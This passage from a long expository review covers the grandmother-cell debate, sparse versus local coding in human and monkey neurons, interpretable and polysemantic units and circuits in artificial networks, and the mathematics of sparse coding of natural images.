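Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2007), therefore dropped the assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness. Magyar and Collins, in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), tested the idea on more detailed counts of how many neurons responded to no picture, to one, to two and so on. A model with a single sparseness fitted these counts very badly. In the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of the neurons responding to 2.6% of things and 93% responding to only 0.1%. The fit was poorer in other areas, especially the parahippocampal cortex.

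Looking only at the responsive neurons can be misleading. With these numbers, if 1,000 hippocampal neurons were tested on 100 pictures, the 70 in the less selective group would produce about 182 responses and the other 930 only about 93. The average sparseness over all neurons is about 0.28%, which is within the range that Waydo and colleagues gave but describes neither group. A neuron that responds to exactly one picture has about an 86% chance of belonging to the more selective group. Even a neuron in that group would respond to about 20 things out of 20,000.

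An electrode also misses most of the neurons around it. Waydo and colleagues report that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a common type of electrode in the hippocampus, but recordings typically identify only one to five. Neurons that never fire during a session don't appear in the data. Collins and Jin estimate that there may be up to 30 times as many undetected silent neurons as reported ones. If all of these belonged to the more selective group, its sparseness would fall from 0.1% to about 0.003%, or less than one thing in 20,000. Collins and Jin therefore argue that the 2005 recordings agree with the grandmother-cell hypothesis. But some of the silent neurons may have a different function, and including them would then make the code look more local than it is. Waydo and colleagues found that leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons in their data raised their estimate from 0.54%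 to 0.9%.

Collins and Jin also answer the objection that a local code needs too many neurons. No brain could give every possible input its own neuron, but a memory system needs neurons only for the patterns it stores. They therefore propose a small distributed population that represents the input and a much larger local population that recognises particular memories, which would explain the two groups in the data.

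### Bowers's case for local codes

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reopened the debate in 2009 with *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He defines local coding as the claim that a unit "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else (quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*). He argues from the highly selective neurons in humans and monkeys. Everyone in the debate accepts that these neurons exist, but his critics dispute almost every step in his argument that they show a local code.

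Bowers distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 reading model, the word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", although that unit stands for "blue" alone. Weak responses to similar things therefore do not refute a local code. Plaut and McClelland accept the example but object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest that he means where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections of one unit, and removing that unit removes the knowledge. Recordings of activity do not directly test this claim about connections, because knowledge can produce activity spread over many neurons whether it is stored in the connections of one unit or many.

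Researchers also disagree about how to account for things that were not tested. Plaut and McClelland cite a monkey study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Defenders of local codes can say that the other 849 neurons stood for faces that the experimenters did not show. But the selective neuron might also have responded to one of those faces, which weakens it as evidence for a local code. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things in the estimate by Waydo and colleagues could all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate concerns distinct things. If each neuron stood for one thing and responded to 0.2% of all things, there could be only 1/0.002 = 500 things in total, far fewer than people recognise. This reply works if all neurons have roughly the same sparseness, but it is weaker against the two-group model, in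 which a minority of neurons produces most of the responses.

Bowers also argued that selective neurons would falsify parallel distributed processing, the family of network models that includes Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's work. His reason was that many researchers take dense codes to be one of its central claims. Plaut and McClelland deny that the approach makes this claim. In their networks, learning determines how many units are active. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs lead to denser codes, while tasks such as recognising words or faces lead to sparser ones. A sparse code in the hippocampus is therefore compatible with their approach, but finding one gives little support to a theory that allows any degree of sparseness.

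Their most general objection is that a local code needs a list of things to represent. A grandmother is easy to list, but a particular piece of toast is harder, because a person sees it once and recognises it through experience with other toast. One neuron for all toast would miss differences that sometimes matter, such as how dark it is. If there were one neuron for every piece ever eaten, recognising the next piece would depend on many neurons together, so the code would no longer be local. This is a strong argument against local codes for everything, but Bowers's definition covers only familiar things, and familiar people and places could still have their own neurons.

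Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, also replied to Bowers. They separate two versions of the grandmother-cell hypothesis. In the first, a single neuron represents each concept, which is very unlikely given how easily researchers find concept cells. In the second, many neurons represent each concept and respond to nothing else. This is possible but very hard to prove, because nobody can show a patient every concept. They propose measuring how sparse a code is instead.

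### Graded responses in monkeys

In *Cortical coding* (2017), Rolls measures sparseness with the graded formula that he and Treves introduced, and gets very different results. In one experiment, 14 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys had a mean sparseness of 0.65 over 23 faces and 45 other images. A neuron that responded to only one image would have scored 1/68, or about 0.015. Subtracting the neurons' spontaneous activity lowered the mean to 0.33. In the monkey hippocampus, neurons that respond to the part of a room the animal is looking at had a mean of 0.34 over 64 locations.

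These values are not directly comparable with the 0.2% to 1% from patients. Magyar and Collins point out that small, variable responses can dominate the graded formula. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 pulses per second for one of 100 pictures and at 1 pulse per second for the other 99. The formula gives 1.19²/4.99, or about 0.28, even though only one response is strong. Subtracting a constant background of 1 corrects this and gives 0.01, but real background activity varies. The tests also differed in other ways. Locations in one room resemble each other more than celebrities and buildings do, and Rolls notes that at least ten times as many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex did not respond to any of the 68 images.

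Rolls's other argument uses information theory. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. On average, a single neuron in the inferior temporal cortex provided about 0.34 bits, and the information grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Each additional neuron thus multiplies the number of faces the group can distinguish. If this growth continued, about 30 neurons could distinguish 1,000 faces, whereas a local code would need about 1,000 neurons.

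With only 20 faces, however, a local code would produce similar totals. A perfectly reliable neuron that responds to only one face carries 0.29 bits on average, and ten such neurons, each responding to a different face, carry 2.66 bits, so the information again grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. The codes differ more clearly in how one neuron's information is spread over the faces. A local neuron would provide 4.32 bits when its own face appears and 0.07 bits for every other face. One of Rolls's neurons provided 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about its three most effective faces and smaller amounts about the rest. Its below-average responses were also informative, because they made some faces less likely.

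These measurements are good evidence against a local code among the responsive neurons in this part of the monkey's visual system. Rolls concedes that an unresponsive neuron might respond to only one image, which nobody has shown it, but says that his laboratory has never found such a neuron and that recordings of the same neurons over many days have not revealed one. His conclusion for humans is less secure, because concept cells lie in a region that receives its input from the visual areas and may recode it more sparsely.

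### Mixed selectivity

Some neurons respond to a combination of properties that has no common name. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of two objects. Many neurons responded to a particular combination of the task, the objects and their order, and the effect of one factor depended on the others.

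Such neurons can serve as the conjunctive units described earlier, which let an output unit respond to the red triangle and the blue square but not to the red square or the blue triangle. A conjunctive unit for red and triangle helps because it is active only when the two occur together. A unit that summed "red" and "triangle" would add nothing, because the output unit could already form that sum. With a weight of 2 on the conjunctive unit, 1 each on blue and square, and 0 each on red and triangle, the red triangle and the blue square both produce 2 and the other two objects produce 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

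Rigotti and colleagues call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. It increases the number of independent dimensions that the activity vectors span, so a simple weighted sum can separate more combinations of conditions. This number fell when the monkeys made errors, which suggests that they relied on the extra dimensions. Mixed selectivity is evidence against a local code in the prefrontal cortex, because the activity of one such neuron is ambiguous without the others. But it does not rule out local units by itself, because a neuron can also respond to only one combination, such as "red triangle".

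Human concept cells seem to mix objects with their context less than monkey hippocampal neurons do. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that context did not alter the responses of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe. In monkeys, Rolls describes hippocampal neurons that respond to an object, to a place, or to a combination of the two. Experience can still change what a human concept cell responds to. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes an experiment in which neurons began to respond to a second thing after patients learned to associate it with the first. In about half the cases, the new response came as quickly as the original one, which suggests that the neuron had changed its selectivity and was not merely responding to a memory of the first thing.

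### Do concept cells respond to concepts?

Some neurons that appear to respond to a person may instead respond to facial features that several people share. A recent study of the hippocampus and amygdala proposed such "feature neurons". Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this interpretation. The study showed each picture only once and counted activity two standard deviations above baseline as a response. If baseline activity were normally distributed, it would exceed that threshold by chance about 2.3% of the time, which is more often than Waydo and colleagues expect a genuine response. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that responses after 438 milliseconds come too late for visual processing and probably reflect memory. However, Quian Quiroga has defended concept cells since 2005, and a late response could still depend on visual similarity.

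Written names are a better test, because a name does not look like a face. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name, including 40 in the amygdala and 31 in the hippocampus. Common visual features are unlikely to explain why these 86 responded to both. The other 228 may respond to a concept only when it appears as a picture, or to some visual property of the picture.

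### Telling a very sparse code from a local one

The most direct test would be to choose a neuron whose preferred thing is known and show the patient many unrelated things. If the neuron responds to a fraction a of all things, the probability that it responds to none of the N things shown is (1 − a)ᴺ. The table gives the N at which this probability falls to 5%.

| Estimate | Fraction of things, a | Things out of 20,000 | Unrelated things to test |
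|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective hippocampal group, Magyar and Collins | 2.6% | 520 | 114 |
| All neurons, Waydo and colleagues | 0.54% | 108 | about 550 |
| More selective hippocampal group, Magyar and Collins | 0.1% | 20 | about 3,000 |
| Strictly local code | 0.005% | 1 | no second response expected |

Showing 3,000 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, would take five hours without pauses, compared with about half an hour for the 2005 sessions. The experimenters would also have to track the same neuron throughout.

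Experimenters would need to decide beforehand which things count as related. Collins and Jin argue that the things that activate a local unit are related in meaning, for example by belonging to one remembered episode, whereas those that activate a unit in a distributed code may share only lower-level features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. After the fact, one can describe this neuron as a unit for "Rocky's opponents" or as a unit that takes part in the patterns for two associated people. Predicting its response to a third opponent before running the test would help to separate these descriptions.

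Lettvin's imaginary operation would not show whether the brain uses a sparse code or a local one. If each thing activates a random 0.54% of the neurons, removing every neuron that responds to one person removes only about 0.54% of those that respond to any unrelated person. The patient would forget one person and recognise almost everyone else, as with a local code.

Even a decisive result for one concept cell would not explain what the silent neurons, which are the majority in the region, do. To find out, researchers would need to detect neurons whether or not they fire, and then test enough different stimuli to learn what, if anything, activates them.

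## Single units that stand for one thing in artificial networks

Brain recordings miss neurons that never fire, and no patient can look at thousands of pictures. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, including silent ones, on millions of inputs, and can switch off any unit and run the same input again. The dispute about local codes has continued anyway, because it also depends on what counts as one thing and what counts as having a function.

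### Privileged axes

In a purely linear network the choice of axes is arbitrary, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation. A ReLU removes this freedom. It turns z = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate z by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Rotating the units of a ReLU layer therefore changes what the network computes. Researchers call the axes of such a layer privileged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for axes that the architecture encourages features to align with, without forcing them to.

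In a transformer, only some axes are privileged in this way. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to widen it, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original width. The entries of the widened vector are the MLP neurons. The second matrix mixes them, so the axes of the MLP's output have no special status. Arora and colleagues compared the two sets of axes in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, by looking for the smallest set of coordinates that lets the model choose between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than output coordinates. This fits the idea that the nonlinearity makes the axes meaningful, but it does not show that each axis has only one meaning.

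### Selective and polysemantic units

The best-known early example is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. One unit tracked whether the text was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote text produced favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the network uses the unit. The unit is local in the sense that its activity has a meaning on its own. Other units may also carry information about sentiment, and the result does not explain what most of them do.

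Four years later, Goh and colleagues found units resembling human concept cells in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes one unit that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Other units respond to art styles or to signs of digital alteration. OpenAI found most units in one version of CLIP easy to interpret. The researchers generated images that made a unit as active as possible and inspected the dataset images that activated it most. Both methods favour the strongest responses, so a unit may look more selective than it is. The Spider-Man unit also responds to more than one thing, as many concept cells do.

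In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for such units in language models with sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a feature using only a few units, or just one. In middle layers, they found units that seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as being in French. In early layers, classifiers could detect many features only by combining units that also responded to other things.

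Polysemantic units are common in both vision and language models. A famous one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision units that respond to "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what activates each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an earlier language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That result could reflect poor explanations as well as polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic units also do not by themselves show that a network has more features than units, which is called superposition and is examined in a later section. They also occur when feature directions are orthogonal but do not line up with individual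 units.

### Selectivity and function

A unit can respond selectively without mattering much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). For each unit in several image classifiers, they compared μ₁, its mean activity for the class that activates it most, with μ₂, its mean activity for all other classes:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂).

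A selectivity score of 0 means that the unit does not distinguish its preferred class from the rest, and 1 means that it is active only for that class. Disabling highly selective units reduced accuracy no more than disabling unselective ones. A researcher who studies only easily labelled units may therefore be studying units that matter no more than the others.

A unit can also score highly without being a good detector of its class. Consider 1,000 equally common classes and a unit whose activity is 10 for one in ten butterfly images and one in 1,000 other images, and 0 for the rest. Its means are 1 and 0.01, so its selectivity is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Yet it misses 90% of the butterflies, and about 91% of the images that activate it show something else. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues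 (2020) found this pattern when they compared several measures on units in AlexNet, an image classifier. The formula above and the share of a unit's strongest responses that come from one class both gave misleadingly high values. Even the most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many non-members, or both. The same was true of units that earlier researchers had called object detectors in other classifiers.

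These results are evidence against the hidden layers of image classifiers having one unit per object class. They do not rule out units that detect other properties, such as fur, because a fur detector would still be a poor dog detector.

Disabling units one at a time can also hide their function, as it does for a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons, spread over six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers switched off all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four others that influence a large share of all predictions, and then switched off members of the group as well. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities for the next word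 are unchanged and grows as they change.

| Neurons removed from the group of six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six neurons produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, but removing it alone changes almost nothing because the others compensate. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them matters. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, lacks this redundancy, and removing one neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

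### Holding several items at once

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues proposed that training produces selective units because they help a network avoid the "superposition catastrophe", the ambiguity that arises when the patterns for several items add up. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, to hold several words at once over the same units. The network learned units for single letters and single words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

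This shows that a network can learn a local code without a designer assigning units to things. It may also explain why Gale and colleagues found nothing comparable in image classifiers, which have to label only one object per image, although the two kinds of network differ in many other ways. The simulation does not show that a local code is necessary, since a sparse distributed code can also hold a few items at once.

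### Circuits of neurons in language models

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues found evidence that individual neurons can be good building blocks for circuits, although until recently most researchers had assumed they were too polysemantic. They tested a model on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers ...", where it has to choose between "like" and "likes". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the top ones, and fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activity. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to preserve its preference almost completely, and disabling them eliminated it almost completely. Circuits built from the elements of a learned dictionary were no smaller.

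A circuit of 200 neurons is sparse relative to the network, but a code that uses 200 neurons for one grammatical distinction is not local. The test also gives little evidence about what the same neurons do in other sentences.

A second experiment comes closer to a single unit with a single role. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method selected 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state.

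Changing the activity of the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group alone, within a range from zero to twice its normal value, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that one neuron has an interpretable effect across related questions. Some other neurons fit their group's label less closely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The explanation also includes only 23 neurons and leaves out 234 other influential ones.

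Both experiments began with a behaviour the researchers had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers did not. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When a group had to account for at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%.

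Many of these groups handle common phrases such as "each other" or suppress a particular word, and few retrieve facts or calculate. Groups for frequent behaviours are easier to find, and the search covers only activity at the last token of a prompt, so the remaining 90% of prompts may depend on small groups that the search missed. The search also cannot show that a neuron has only one function, because each run of the grouping algorithm assigns every neuron to a single group.

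A case cited by Shilov and colleagues shows why it is hard to count a neuron's jobs. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that carry out addition, both in arithmetic and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. One could describe these neurons as responding to four unrelated subjects, or as doing one thing, addition, wherever it is needed. The second description better explains why the subjects occur together. Under either description, the sum depends on the group, and no single neuron stands for it.

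### Training networks to have simpler units

Researchers can also train a network under constraints that make it hard to spread a concept over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models that predict Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could draw on or influence only a few others. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activities to be nonzero, so the sparse weights may not account for everything they found.

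They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. At equal performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models.

In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron is active after an opening mark, whether single or double. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. Each neuron can be interpreted on its own, though the second represents a contrast rather than one thing.

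The explanation of another circuit led to a successful prediction, which is stronger evidence than a label fitted to known responses. To track how deeply lists are nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores the result in the activity of one unit. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

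Even here the code is only partly local. Some units kept their interpretation across all the training data, but others did not, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Training can thus push a network towards a local code, but this does not show that ordinary networks have one. In one experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with a dense one and learned a translation between their activities. When they changed a single coordinate for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A concept on one axis in the sparse model may therefore correspond to a pattern over many axes in the dense one.

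A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not the case in dense models.

### Were polysemantic units misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most units in ordinary networks have one main meaning. He helped publicise the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, but now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

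This could be the relabelling that Spratling and Johnson criticise. The responses to pool tables count against that objection, because a list containing only cats and cars would not predict them. Another of Cammarata's examples, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, is more convincing. A neuron in a language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

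Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit acquires related meanings one after another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This sequence explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but someone who sees only the neuron's activity still cannot tell which meaning is present.

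His estimates are much higher than the 1.7% from 2023. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he judged that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

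The standards differ, however. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on one token in 1,000, always for the same reason, and otherwise varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It clearly has one main job. But the rare strong responses contribute about 0.10 to the variance and the background contributes about 0.25, so a perfect account of the main job would explain only about 29% of the variance. The neuron would pass Cammarata's test and fail the one from 2023. Some of the increase surely reflects better tools, but one cannot tell how much from the two percentages.

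According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that a description of a neuron's main function can ever be guaranteed complete, since the neuron might do something different in combination with others. Shilov and colleagues cite a more systematic test, a November 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues in which short descriptions predicted the strong activity of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Predicting weak activity, which may account for much of the variance, is a harder test.

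Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, they may not form a local code for the things people want to find. He expects deception, for example, to involve many narrower building blocks. The neuron for each block would have its own meaning, like a letter unit in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model, but deception would be a pattern across many such neurons, just as a word is a pattern across letter units.

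## Sparse coding of natural images and the visual cortex

The existence of selective neurons and selective artificial units does not explain why a visual system would use a sparse code. According to the theory of sparse coding, the reason lies in the images that animals see.

### Efficient coding and natural images

In 1961, eleven years before his neuron doctrine, Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis. It holds that early sensory neurons transform their input to carry as much information as possible with limited resources, mainly by removing redundancy. Images are highly redundant because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) note that the signals of about 100 million photoreceptors must pass through about one million optic nerve fibres. They add that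 "efficient" here refers to information, not energy.

How efficient a code is depends on the images it describes. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, showed this with two artificial images, one of scattered dots and one that was the sum of ten striped patterns. A list of the 1% of pixels that contain a dot describes the first image, but describing it with striped patterns would take almost every possible pattern. The second image needs only ten striped patterns, but a list of pixels would have to include most of the pixels.

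Field then tested six photographs of natural scenery with filters that each respond to stripes of a particular width and angle in one region of the image. He varied the filters' bandwidth, which is the range of stripe widths to which a filter responds. Bandwidth is measured in octaves, and one octave is a doubling of the number of stripes per unit of distance. Keeping the number of filters constant, he calculated how much of the variance in the responses came from the most active few per cent. With one possible exception, this share peaked at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves. Simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle, have bandwidths of about 1.5 octaves.

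Filters like those in the cortex therefore describe natural images sparsely. Field cautioned that six photographs could not prove a general claim. He also compared only filters that already resembled simple cells, so a very different set might have done better.

### Why removing correlations is not enough

Bruno Olshausen and Field later let an algorithm find the filters. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), they explain why an older method, principal components analysis (PCA), had failed. PCA finds orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, and the coefficients on these directions are uncorrelated. For patches of natural images, the components spread over the whole patch, whereas simple cells respond to small regions. PCA also uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not reveal edges. It gives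 the same components even when the stripe patterns that make up the images are shifted at random, which destroys the edges.

PCA can miss the directions along which data have a sparse code. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, describes an illustration by Field in which the data lie along two lines that are not perpendicular. Suppose the lines have directions φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each data point lies on one of them, equally often and with equal variance. The principal components are then about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which bisect the angles between the lines. The point (3, 0) has coefficients of 2.68 and 1.34 on these components, but it needs only one coefficient, 3, on φ₁. The PCA coefficients are uncorrelated, but both are nonzero for every data point except the origin.

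### The objective and the algorithm

Let y be the list of pixel values in a small image patch. Sparse coding describes it as

y ≈ Φx.

The theory assigns one neuron to each coefficient. The activity of neuron i is xᵢ, and φᵢ is the small picture that this neuron adds to the description of the patch. The neurons' activities therefore form the sparse vector x, while the input pixels form the dense vector y. In the model h = Φx introduced at the start, the units' activities instead form the mixture h. A later section examines this arrangement for communication between brain areas.

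Both the dictionary Φ and the coefficients are unknown. Olshausen and Field choose them to make the following quantity small, on average over many patches:

E = ‖y − Φx‖₂² + λ[S(x₁) + S(x₂) + … + S(xₙ)].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including S(x) = |x| and S(x) = log(1 + x²), and obtained similar results. Both give a smaller penalty to a vector with a few large entries than to one of the same Euclidean length with many small entries.

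The algorithm starts with random directions and repeats three steps:

1. Keep Φ fixed and find, for each patch in a batch, the coefficients x that minimise E.
2. Keep these coefficients fixed and add to each direction φᵢ a small multiple η of the average of xᵢ(y − Φx).
3. Rescale the directions to a standard length.

The vector y − Φx is the part of the patch that the reconstruction misses. When a neuron is active, the second step moves its direction towards this missing part. For example, suppose there is one direction φ = (1, 0), the patch is y = (3, 1), the penalty is |x| and λ = 2. The best coefficient is 2, as the next subsection shows, so the missing part is (1, 1) and E is 2 + 4 = 6. With η = 0.1, the direction becomes (1, 0) + 0.1 × 2 × (1, 1) = (1.2, 0.2), or about (0.99, 0.16) after rescaling to length 1. This direction is closer to that of the patch, and the smallest possible E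 falls to about 5.5.

Without the third step, the algorithm could reduce the penalty without finding any structure. Making a direction 100 times longer and its coefficient 100 times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but divides an absolute-value penalty by 100. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, notes that the directions would grow without limit and calls the rescaling step rather ad hoc.

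With the absolute-value penalty, the first step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Finding Φ and x together is not a convex problem, so different random starts can lead to different dictionaries. Even when the dictionary is known, a small E does not guarantee that x contains the true causes of the patch. The next section gives conditions under which a sparse solution is exactly right.

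### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single direction of length 1. Let b = φ·y be its dot product with the patch. Apart from a constant, E is then

(b − x)² + λ|x|.

Suppose that b is positive. For x > 0, the slope of this expression is −2(b − x) + λ, which is zero at x = b − λ/2. If b is less than λ/2, that point is negative, and the slope is positive for every x > 0. Any activity then costs more in penalty than it saves in error, so the best coefficient is exactly 0. The same argument applies to negative b with the signs reversed. The solution is therefore

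- x = b − λ/2 if b > λ/2,
- x = 0 if b lies between −λ/2 and λ/2,
- x = b + λ/2 if b < −λ/2.

This rule is called soft thresholding. The absolute value can produce exact zeros because its slope stays the same size near zero. The slope of x² approaches zero there, so a squared penalty barely shrinks very small coefficients and leaves them nonzero. The table gives the best coefficient for three penalties with λ = 2.

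| Penalty S(x) | b = 0.8 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| log(1 + x²) | 0.28 | 2.26 | 9.80 |
| x² | 0.27 | 1 | 3.33 |

The absolute-value penalty also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero. If the patch is exactly 3φ, the estimate is 2, so the reconstructed pattern is a third too weak. The reduction is always λ/2, which is a larger fraction of a weak pattern than of a strong one. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the active coefficients and then refit them without it, which restores the value 3 here. The logarithmic penalty shrinks strong coefficients less, but it makes weak ones small without making them zero. Olshausen and Field used the logarithmic penalty for their main experiment, so "sparse" there means that most coefficients are close to zero.

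If x cannot be negative, as with firing rates, soft thresholding becomes x = max{b − λ/2, 0}, which is a ReLU unit with a bias of −λ/2.

### The penalty as a prior

Olshausen, following work by Harpur and Prager, shows that E also has an interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose that each patch is Φx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the coefficients are independent with density proportional to e^(−β|x|). This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability density of x given y is, apart from a constant,

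‖y − Φx‖₂²/(2σ²) + β(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Multiplying by 2σ² gives E with λ = 2σ²β. The x that minimises E is therefore the most probable one under these assumptions. The soft threshold λ/2 equals σ²β, so it rises with the noise and with β. The average size of a coefficient under the Laplace distribution is 1/β, so a higher β amounts to assuming weaker coefficients. In the same way, the penalty log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution when β = 1, and x² corresponds to a Gaussian.

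Under a Laplace prior, a coefficient has probability 0 of being exactly zero, because the density is continuous. Exact zeros arise because the algorithm computes the single most probable x, and the prior's sharp peak at zero often makes some coefficients of that x exactly zero. Averaging over all plausible values of x would give small nonzero coefficients instead.

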